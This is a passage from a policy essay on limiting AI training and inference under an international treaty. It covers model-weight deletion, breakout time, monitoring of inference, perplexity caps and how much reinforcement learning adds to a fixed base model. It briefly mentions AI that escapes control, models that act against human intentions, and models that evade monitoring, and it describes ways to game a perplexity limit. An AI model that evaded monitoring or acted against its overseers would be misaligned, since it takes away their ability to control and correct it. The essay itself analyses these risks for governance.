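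The company's most speculative reason is that models may have interests that deletion would harm. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the welfare of digital minds, describes the commitment as a welcome precedent but argues that the direct case for keeping weights is weaker than it may first seem.

A comment on the online version of *On model weight preservation* suggests a middle course, which is to keep dangerous weights offline and isolated, as laboratories keep smallpox. This would preserve them for research and make theft harder, but it would do little to prevent breakout if the government guarding the weights decided to break the agreement.

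### A guessed target

Nobody can measure how many months a model is from becoming dangerous. The essay concedes that the target is somewhat arbitrary but argues that any threshold would be. This argument has some merit, since the draft treaty's FLOP limits are also a gamble.

Although both thresholds are guesses, a 1e24 FLOP limit would be easier to enforce once governments had agreed on it, because inspectors can count operations but can't measure breakout time directly. A model's owner would have every reason to argue that it was three years from danger, and a rival to argue that it was one year. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for informal forecasts of how much further training would improve a model's test results, and the company admitted that estimating what others might do with a modified or stolen model was "very difficult". Governments would be relying on similar forecasts to decide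 whether to destroy extremely valuable property.

A more practical version would use the estimated breakout time to set rules that inspectors can check, such as a list of models and a maximum number of chips. Experts would still disagree about the estimate, but at scheduled reviews rather than during every inspection.

### Reduced willingness to sign

The draft treaty offers members continued use of existing AI as a reason to join, and deletion would withdraw part of that offer. Deletion would also affect countries unevenly, because American companies would have to destroy their best closed models while the open-weight models that Chinese companies have published would survive. This would add to the loss of America's technological lead, which Scher and colleagues already list among the drawbacks of their plan.

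One reply is that states have given up valuable weapons before. The naval and START treaties are better precedents for destroying some models than for keeping them all. Another is that governments could choose their own mix of destroying models and giving up chips. A country that wanted to keep its best model could accept fewer chips, as long as the model was far enough from being dangerous for the smaller chip supply to make up for keeping it.

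A further difficulty is that deletion down to the open-weight floor would remove the leader's head start, which gives it time to respond if a trailing country cheats. Gan's model measures that time as how long the follower would need to catch a paused leader. With the follower six months behind, it is 12 months at the start of the pause. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it falls to 4.4 months, and deterring a breakout takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan finds that an agreement between equals holds only if a cheat would need a lead of at least 6.9 months to gain a decisive advantage.

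Deletion could therefore move both countries further from dangerous AI and still make each more afraid of the other. If governments mainly fear an engineered pandemic or an AI that escapes control, how far they are from AI that could cause either matters more than who is ahead. If they mainly fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage, the United States would have good reason to refuse deletion.

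## The case for controlling how models are run as well as how they are trained

A cap on training can limit only the abilities that come from training. Some researchers argue that a growing share of abilities now comes from inference, which the cap does not cover. On this view, an agreement would also have to limit, or at least monitor, how people run models.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, made the argument in February 2025 in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, which he revised that October as *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*.

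### Inference in deployment

Ord considers what happens if developers use extra computation for inference instead of pretraining. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he compared pretraining to putting an employee through school and university, and inference to giving that employee more time to do the job. The consequences depend on whether the extra inference happens in deployment, when people use the finished model, or in the laboratory as part of training.

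Ord wrote in February that rapid growth of inference in deployment would "derail" governance by training thresholds. The EU's AI Act has a threshold of 1e25 FLOP, and an American executive order, since revoked, had one of 1e26. Gradient Flow's *AI Governance at the Crossroads* points out that a model trained below such a threshold can reach advanced abilities later if its users spend enough on running it. Suppose a model trained with 5e24 FLOP, given a hundred times as long on each problem, does as well as a model trained with 5e25 FLOP that answers quickly. Only the second model's training would exceed the EU's threshold.

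Training compute is already a poor guide to which models are at the frontier. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in December 2026. He said that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and often far less. Better training methods probably explain much of this, so the disclosure supports Ord's conclusion about thresholds more than his explanation for it.

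Ord also expects model weights to become less worth stealing as deployment uses more inference. A thief avoids the cost of training the model but still has to pay to run it. If training cost $100 million, the theft saves 99% of the total when the thief's project needs $1 million of inference, but only 10% when it needs $900 million. For the same reason, publishing a model's weights helps others less when the model is expensive to run well.

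In October, Ord weakened this claim, writing that the importance of open-weight models and of securing closed ones would fall "somewhat". The weaker wording fits breakout better, because a state with its own data centres has already paid for the chips, and without the weights it would have to pretrain a model before it could use them for anything dangerous.

Ord also predicts that the first human-level models would have less impact, because a high running cost limits how many copies anyone can use at once. A state that upgraded a retained model might get the equivalent of a few hundred extra researchers instead of a few million. He expects less need for high-power data centres as well, which are among the easiest things for an inspector to find.

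### Inference inside training

Ord finds the effects of using inference during training more ambiguous. At one extreme, it could revive pretraining, for instance by having models write new training data. At the other, it could lead to a form of recursive self-improvement known as iterated distillation and amplification. A developer gives a model extra time on each problem so that its answers are better than usual, trains it to produce answers of that quality quickly, and then repeats the process with the improved model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero went from random play to superhuman Go by a similar method, but it could learn from the clear winner of each game, and most work has no such clear measure of success.

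When a laboratory uses inference to train a model, stealing the weights becomes more attractive again, because the improvement stays in the weights and a thief gets it without repeating the inference. Thresholds also work better if regulators count the inference as part of the training.

An upgrade to a retained model would probably use inference both during training and afterwards. Reinforcement learning uses it to generate the model's attempts at tasks, and the resulting model often reasons for longer each time someone uses it. Guarding the weights would therefore still matter, but counting training compute would miss the part of the gain that comes from longer reasoning.

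### What controls on use would involve

The most detailed recent scheme for monitoring inference is meant for AI companies, not states. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company log everything it runs on its chips, classify each job by whether it helps build more capable AI, and publish the totals after an independent auditor has checked them. Depending on the kind of work, a log entry could include the user, the type of chip, the model and a transcript.

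The categories deal with much of what Ord describes. A company would count reinforcement-learning attempts and its own coding agents as internal inference, separately from the computation that serves customers. It would also report how much of its customer traffic it later trained on, so that it couldn't produce training data and report the computation as ordinary use.

Counting chip-hours reveals almost nothing about what people ask a model. But to tell whether a customer is summarising contracts or developing better AI, an inspector has to learn something about the content, which may be medical, legal or commercially secret. An automatic classifier could read it instead of a person, but even a very accurate one would make many mistakes. If a service handled a billion conversations a day and the classifier wrongly flagged one in 100,000, people would have to review 10,000 innocent conversations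 daily.

A government could instead approve models one by one. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that a developer send an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint of the exact weights) and then wait 10 to 90 days before using that version internally for anything except safety tests. The rule would apply only to versions substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait.

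Any further training changes the weights and therefore the hash, so this rule would catch an upgrade by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Scaffolding leaves the hash unchanged, so inspectors would have to retest an approved model whenever the software around it improved substantially. If the wait also applied to public releases, users would get improvements and fixes later. The proposal would let the auditor release a version early in an emergency.

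Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants the government to be able to block releases and internal uses that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports this power but expects the judgements involved to be contested, because the science of risk assessment is still immature.

Regulators could also require developers to declare an inference budget, the most computation that a user may spend on one task without special permission. Most people would never reach it, but mathematicians or drug researchers who run a model for days might, and they would need a licence. To stop users from splitting a large job among many accounts, providers would have to verify identities, which would end anonymous use for everyone. The budget would also limit one source of inequality. Ord told 80,000 Hours that inference scaling will make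 access to AI unequal, and cited an OpenAI subscription that cost ten times as much as the ordinary one.

A declared budget is of little use unless someone has tested what the model can do with it. Testing at several budgets would show how fast ability rises with spending, without intruding on users, but it would be expensive. Running the same test at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times the normal budget costs 1,111 times as much as running it once at the normal budget, and the largest run accounts for nine-tenths of that. A state with its own data centres could still run the model at a budget well above the highest one the testers could afford.

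Limits on the total number of chips avoid most of these difficulties, since inspectors need to know only how many chips exist and where they are. Such limits restrict both training and inference, and inspectors learn nothing about anyone's conversations. But they also make AI scarcer and more expensive for everyone, including people who use it for harmless tasks such as writing a letter.

Larsen and Dean's plan is meant to spare users by limiting how companies divide their chips. In one of their examples, research to improve AI falls from 64% of a company's computing to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. However, the company would still have the chips and could return them to research if the agreement broke down.

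### Why inference is hard to police

Opponents of inference controls reply that training is far easier to detect. Scher and colleagues would rely on the fast connections that training needs, and inference has no comparable requirement. Ord's prediction about data centres strengthens this reply, because if inference can run at many small sites, a state could hide it by spreading it out. Barnett has noted that a few chips may be enough to run a leading open model.

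Controls on use would also be more intrusive than controls on training. Inspectors of training look at a company's code and data, but inspectors of inference might have to see what a country's citizens, businesses and armed forces are doing with AI. Few governments would let a rival's inspectors see that.

How well controls on running models would work depends on the danger. AI research takes many chips, partly because it requires running experiments, so a project to build a much stronger system would be hard to hide in small sites. Monitoring large data centres and limiting chips could therefore restrain it. But if a retained model could help someone make a biological weapon using a handful of chips for a week, no realistic inspection of inference would stop them. Governments would have to keep people from getting the weights or rely on other protections, such as controls on laboratory materials.

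### The delay to Anthropic's next model

The first partial test of a limit on pretraining came in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that existing models stayed available and that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work.

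According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The estimate is small mainly because the model assumes that Anthropic's research continues. During the six weeks, staff can still look for better algorithms, run experiments and improve existing models through post-training. When pretraining starts in January, they can use what they have found. If all research had stopped as well, the delay would have been closer to the full six weeks.

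The company does lose the help that the new model would have given its researchers. Suppose this model would have made research 6% faster than the current one does. In 42 days without it, the company would lose 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half, days of progress. The forecasters' actual calculation is more complicated, because faster research leads to better AI models, which speed up research again.

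Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest model to study a different measure, which would make companies wait before using each new model in their own research. They give a similar explanation for the modest delay. Research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

The forecasts also depend on how much AI speeds up research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relies on an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR thinks Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guesses that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration.

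According to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), the forecasters' model also assumes that computing power will grow at a fixed rate of about 180% a year and that the research judgement of AI systems will improve quickly. ronbodkin built a variant in which one part of that judgement, the ability to tell whether a promising result will be useful in practice, improves one-sixth as fast. In that variant, AI that outperforms top experts arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. ronbodkin did not recalculate the effect of Anthropic's delay, but the 20-month shift shows how sensitive such forecasts are to assumptions that nobody can yet check.

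The same group has estimated the effect of other measures:

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before each new model may assist AI research | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is | Lifland |
| The same wait, lasting 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
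| Research to improve AI may use at most 15% of computing | About a year until an intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

The milestones differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. A 14-day wait has more effect than a six-week delay because it applies to every new model, while the delay happens once. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

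These figures support the view that a limit on pretraining achieves little if research and other uses of the chips continue. They don't show that a lasting cap would achieve almost nothing, because Anthropic's delay ends in January, and a new model can then make up most of the lost time. Under a permanent cap there would be no new model, and progress would have to come from upgrading the old ones.

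### Limiting how well models predict text

A week before Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different kind of limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Companies would agree not to train models past certain levels of perplexity, and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Perplexity measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in a passage, the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or parts of words). Log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test. In natural logarithms, that is about as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

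Such a limit has an advantage over one expressed in FLOP because it accounts for better algorithms and data. A company that got more out of the same computation would reach the limit sooner.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea but pointed out that perplexity leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his figures, which use a combined score for overall ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the later reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

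GPT-4o and o3 also had similar losses, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point difference between the two models to reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily raise a model's loss without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite however capable it is. A subtler version might assign one token in every thousand a probability of e^−100. That would add 0.1 to the average loss, which is equivalent to nearly eight months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace. Auditors might detect this by reading the training code, or by training the model briefly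 to see what it could really do.

Even honest measurements can be misleading. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its models' perplexity per token. To compare models fairly, companies would have to measure perplexity per character on the same text.

Kaplan's third objection, which matters most for retained models, is that an agreement limiting only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

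Larsen and colleagues agree that the limit would be incomplete. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into an AI that can replace the best human researchers, and such an AI could probably build even more capable systems despite the limit. They would still welcome the limit as a start, and want it to restrict pretraining research too, so that companies don't accumulate better methods to use once it ends.

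Pretraining still matters, however. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets OpenAI's data as showing that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, but that its base models then began to improve again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that log-perplexity has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. A cap on pretraining would now block a source of rapid improvement, though it would leave others open.

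Kaplan would track perplexity alongside the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues addresses part of his objection differently, by limiting reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Companies that could do little of either would still have a strong incentive to spend more on inference, which the draft does not limit.

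## How much reinforcement learning and fine-tuning add to a fixed base model

All three positions depend on how much a retained model could improve with further training. The clearest evidence comes from developers who kept the same or nearly the same base model and changed the training that followed.

### How reinforcement learning works

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe in detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek taught a base model to reason. They used problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer can check. Each training step had four parts:

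1. The software picked 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each, reasoning before it gave a result.
2. A program scored every answer. In mathematics it compared the result with the known solution, and in programming it ran the code against a set of tests. It also gave credit for a required layout.
3. For each question, the algorithm compared every score with the average of the 16. It calculated an "advantage", which is (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.
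4. The algorithm adjusted the weights so that answers with a positive advantage became more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Two further terms in the formula kept each adjustment small.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and each right answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training only makes the model more likely to repeat whatever worked, without showing it how to solve the problem.

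If all 16 answers are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16, compared with 0.16% for a model that solves it once in 10,000. The method therefore works best on problems that the model can already solve sometimes.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, in which the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When researchers took the most common of several answers to each problem, the score reached 86.7%. The model also began to write much longer answers and to go back over its own work. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens, and both scores and answer lengths jumped.

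### Three models from one line

The model from that experiment was DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek then trained the better-known R1 from the same base, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The base was much more expensive to train. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip for the Chinese market. V3's full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That training used about 2.9e24 FLOP, based on the formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025).

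DeepSeek used 512 of the same chips for 198 hours to train R1-Zero and for about 80 hours to train R1. Preparing training examples brought the total to 147,000 chip-hours and $294,000, about 5% of what V3 had cost. These figures cover only the final runs, not staff or earlier experiments on smaller models.

Guo and colleagues don't give a figure in FLOP, and any estimate depends on the method. If the chips had worked as efficiently as in V3's pretraining, the project's 147,000 chip-hours would come to about 1.7e23 FLOP. But chips usually do much less arithmetic per hour when a model is generating answers than when it is training on existing text. Counting tokens gives a lower figure. If R1-Zero's answers averaged 8,000 tokens, and each token took ten operations for each of the 37 billion weights V3 uses at a time, R1-Zero took about 1.6e22 FLOP. The ten operations are two to generate the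 token, two to compare the model with an earlier version, and six to train on it. Scaling up by chip-hours gives about 2.3e22 FLOP for the whole project.

The draft treaty's limit of 1e23 FLOP for further training lies between the two estimates, so one of the field's best-known upgrades might have been legal with approval, or might have exceeded the limit by 70%.

DeepSeek released its next major model, V3.2, in December 2025. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. If that refers to V3's original pretraining, the budget was more than 266,000 chip-hours, $530,000 and roughly 3e23 FLOP.

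| | V3 | R1 | V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training behind this step | Pretraining and light post-training | Fine-tuning and RL | Added pretraining, then fine-tuning and RL |
| H800 hours | 2.788 million | 147,000 | More than 266,000 for post-training |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $5.6 million | $294,000 | More than $530,000 for post-training |
| Estimated FLOP | 3e24 | 2.3e22 to 1.7e23 | More than 3e23, plus 2e23 of added pretraining |
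| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 82.4% |
| Codeforces (contest programming, rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2386 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2% | 65.9% | 83.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 73.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 75.9% | 84.0% | 85.0% |

V3's brief post-training already drew on the R1 series, so the gain from V3 to R1 understates what reasoning training added. DeepSeek also changed the software it used for SWE-bench and the set of LiveCodeBench problems between R1 and V3.2, which makes their scores on those benchmarks less comparable.

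More importantly, V3.2 started from a slightly different base. DeepSeek began with the base of a later model, V3.1-Terminus, which it had already adapted to handle longer texts, and pretrained it on another 946 billion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token, this step took about 2.1e23 FLOP, enough on its own to break the draft treaty's limit. But it was meant to reduce the compute needed to handle long texts, and it doesn't seem to have made the model more capable. When DeepSeek applied the same post-training to the bases with and without the change, the two models performed about equally well. Most of V3.2's advantage over V3.1-Terminus therefore probably came from post-training.

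DeepSeek's models improved mainly on the kinds of tasks they were trained on. R1 was only slightly better than V3 at repairing software, and Guo and colleagues explain that they had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long. For V3.2, DeepSeek turned real bug reports into about 25,000 automatically checked tasks, and the software repair score rose by 24 points. Broad knowledge, which V3.2's training did not target, hardly changed.

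Training goals can also conflict. R1-Zero scored 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, higher than the finished R1, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read. The training that made R1 more pleasant to use seems to have reduced its scientific ability to some extent. A state that wanted only that ability could accept a model with hard-to-read output.

### Fine-tuning on another model's answers

The same project shows that fine-tuning needs little computation when good examples already exist. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 worked answers, most of them from a partly trained version of R1, and fine-tuned several smaller models on them, including Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

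*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek's version with Alibaba's own finished version of the same base model. DeepSeek's version scored 70.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 15.7% for Alibaba's, and 61.8% on graduate-level science, against 44.6%. But it did far worse on a test of general chat, with 26.2% against 81.9%, and slightly worse on questions about obscure facts.

The examples contained about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. Three passes through a model of this size take about 2.5e21 FLOP, a quarter of the amount at which the draft treaty would start requiring approval. Because this is distillation, it shows only how little compute a weaker retained model could need to catch up with a stronger one.

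### Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

A more recent pair of models may also share a base. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. Grok 4.6 followed five weeks later. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) places it in the same "1.5T-scale model family" as Grok 4.5 and describes it as an extension of that model. This is consistent with a shared base, but the card's description of the training doesn't state that both models started from the same pretrained weights.

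The improvement was substantial. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) reports that the model's score rose from 54% to 65.9% on DeepSWE, which tests long software tasks, and from 15.7% to 26% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. On APEX-Agents, which simulates professional work such as investment banking, the score rose from 47.1% to 57.5%. The score on CursorBench, another programming test, rose by only about three points.

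Reinforcement learning doesn't account for all of Grok 4.6's improvement over Grok 4.5. Before that stage, Grok 4.6 went through a longer "supplemental training" run than Grok 4.5, on engineering texts and AI-written material, with a better optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights). SpaceXAI says this run gave the later stages a stronger foundation. The company hasn't published compute figures for any stage, so comparing the two models can't show how much improvement 1e23 FLOP would produce.

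In a breakout, the owner of a strong retained model could use it to produce much of the material needed to upgrade it. SpaceXAI used Grok 4.5 to write the examples on which it fine-tuned Grok 4.6, with automatic checks to remove bad ones. DeepSeek likewise used V3.2 to build training tasks for itself.

### What reasoning training saves

A compute-equivalent gain measures an improvement by how many times training compute would have to grow to match it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates such a gain for reasoning training in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). It finds that the new techniques let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and still get the same performance.

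In Epoch AI's example, a developer who had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on older kinds of post-training could now spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI warns that it based the estimate on limited data and that the saving varies by test.

Results like a tenfold gain for 1% of the original budget worry people who want to destroy strong weights. But a developer can get this gain only once, and nearly all the leading models of December 2026 have already had reasoning training. A cap that started from the base models of 2024 would have left this gain available to anyone, while one that started now would leave whatever gains come after reasoning training.

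### Ord's exchange rates

Toby Ord, who argued that inference undermines training thresholds, has also tried to measure how much reinforcement learning and inference improve a model. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses two charts of AIME scores that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. The score rose from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning, and from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference.

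On charts like these, where each step along the horizontal axis means ten times more computation, the line for inference is about twice as steep as the line for reinforcement learning. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times more computation with inference and about 10,000 times more with reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI chart fits this, since o1 and its successor o3 together went from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in computation.

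To include pretraining in the comparison, Ord uses two older estimates, one from research on board games, that 1,000 times more inference is equivalent to about 100 times more training. Scaling up reinforcement learning by a factor of R is then equivalent to scaling up inference by the square root of R, or pretraining by the cube root of R.

| Increase in reinforcement learning | Equivalent increase in inference | Equivalent increase in pretraining |
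|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 100-fold | 10-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 10,000-fold | 100-fold | 22-fold |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1,000-fold | 100-fold |

The last row is roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. These gains are small for the computation they require, and reinforcement learning seemed efficient only because developers started with so little of it. If it took 1% as much computation as pretraining for o1 and 10% for o3, the tenfold increase raised the total computation used in training by less than a tenth.

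Scaling up reinforcement learning adds little to a model's total training computation only while it uses much less than pretraining. Based on a chart from xAI, Grok 4 appears to have used as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining by July 2025. If each uses 1 unit, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times. Ord calculates that a millionfold increase would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips used for Grok 4 with five data centres the size of the one that held them all.

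In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord expected in October 2025 that cheap growth would end after one more tenfold increase. In the version he finished in November, he allowed for a tenfold or a hundredfold increase. Models have improved a great deal since then, but pretraining also began to improve faster in February 2026, so their progress is not a clean test of his estimate.

He also argues that much of what reinforcement learning achieves comes from teaching a model to use longer reasoning well. In his example, Anthropic's first reasoning model was only slightly better than its predecessor when both wrote the same amount, and most of the improvement came from letting it write about 30 times more. DeepSeek's results are consistent with this. When it trained a version of V3.2 with a weaker penalty for long answers, the Codeforces rating rose from 2386 to 2701 and the average answer grew from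 42,000 tokens to 77,000. Much of an upgrade's benefit would therefore depend on the owner supplying extra computation each time someone used the model.

### Epoch AI's objections

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts part of this but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of the original charts, and Ord read the slopes from a handful of points. His own rounded percentages give a rise of 33 points for each hundredfold increase. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about a 4,300-fold increase, less than half his figure.

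Better algorithms could also change the slope. Epoch AI cites a scaling study in which a newer method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. The study used far less computation than OpenAI's models received, however. If a doubled slope held at large scale, scaling reinforcement learning would help as much as scaling inference, and a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning would equal 22 times more pretraining instead of 4.6.

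The gains depend on the ceiling as well as the slope, because no score can rise forever. Ord assumes that the straight lines on OpenAI's charts are the middle of an S-shaped curve, which flattens as it approaches a ceiling. A better algorithm might raise that ceiling or only help the model reach it sooner. Suppose a model can never get above 60% on some test with a given method. A tenfold increase in computation might take it from 30% to 45%, the next from 45% to 54%, and the one after that from 54% to 58%. Someone who had seen only the first increase would badly overestimate the third. A violator with a retained model wouldn't know how close it was to its ceiling without running the training.

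Epoch AI's other objection concerns the cost of running the models. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to do the same, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability generally falls 5- to 10-fold each year.

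A training cap would slow that trend, because much of it comes from training new, smaller models to do what larger ones did, or training existing ones to reason more briefly. Faster software for running models and cheaper chips would still contribute to it. Epoch AI's point is a good answer to Ord on the economics of the AI industry, but it applies less under a cap.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

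How far a fixed base model can be improved may depend on whether reinforcement learning can create abilities the model lacked or only elicits existing ones, making the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally.

*Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, defends the first view. It compares a base model to the chassis and engine a Formula 1 team brings to the first race, and post-training to the aerodynamic changes that make the car much faster during the season. In one example, developers raised a small open model's average score from 35 to 48 by redoing the post-training while leaving most of the pretraining alone. The essay also points out that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems now gives far better results than earlier researchers got by fine-tuning on as many as 14 million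 examples. The model probably isn't learning mathematics from so few problems.

Some of the strongest support comes from the developers. Guo and colleagues write that V3-Base had seen a large amount of mathematical reasoning in pretraining, including answers by OpenAI's models that happened to be on the web. They say this let the model produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could pick out and strengthen. When DeepSeek later built practice tasks for V3.2, it kept only those the model had solved at least once in 100 attempts.

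Ettinger and colleagues note that in some experiments, rewards unrelated to whether an answer was right improved a model as much as correct rewards did. One explanation is that the test problems were already in the model's training data, so almost any further training led it to produce the answers. To rule this out for their own Olmo 3 models, Ettinger and colleagues published all the data behind them and removed any overlap between the practice problems and the pretraining text.

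There is also evidence that post-training can teach a model new skills. Epoch AI holds that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks that they previously could not do with any amount of inference, including many of METR's long software tasks. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the model did well with tools and environments absent from its reinforcement learning, so it had learned more than a set of particular tasks. Even Interconnects grants that post-training can add skills, though it says it is hard to tell when a skill is new.

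Researchers can directly test whether training adds new abilities or only makes success more frequent by having a base model and its trained version attempt the same problems many times. Training has added something if the trained model solves problems that the base model never does. But the base model can also get answers right by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random has a 63% chance of giving the right one at least once in 1,000 attempts. A fair test would have to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

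The distinction between teaching a model new skills and making its existing ones more reliable matters less for long tasks. If a base model gets each step of a 20-step task right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task in 1.2% of attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the reliability of each step to 98%, the model completes the task in 67% of attempts. With 100 steps, the base model would succeed about twice in ten billion attempts and the trained one 13% of the time. The trained model can therefore do a task that the base model would in practice never complete, even though training taught it no new step.

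This example suggests that both sides are partly right. Reinforcement learning probably builds mostly on what the model learned in pretraining, but it can still produce abilities that are new for practical purposes. For short problems, the evidence favors the elicitation view.

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, pretraining determines how capable the model can become. Inspectors could then roughly estimate how dangerous a retained model might become by giving it thousands of attempts at each task and looking for rare successes. That would make it safer to keep models that passed, and would strengthen the case for destroying the few with the most capable bases. If reinforcement learning creates new abilities, the model's potential depends on how much computation and how many checkable tasks the owner has. No test of the existing model could then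 establish that it was safe to keep, and safety would depend mainly on the limit on further training.

Testing a base model with many attempts would reveal no successes on long tasks, even if training only elicited abilities the model already had. Inspectors would have to test the separate steps and estimate how reliable training could make each one.

### Current budgets and the 1e23 limit

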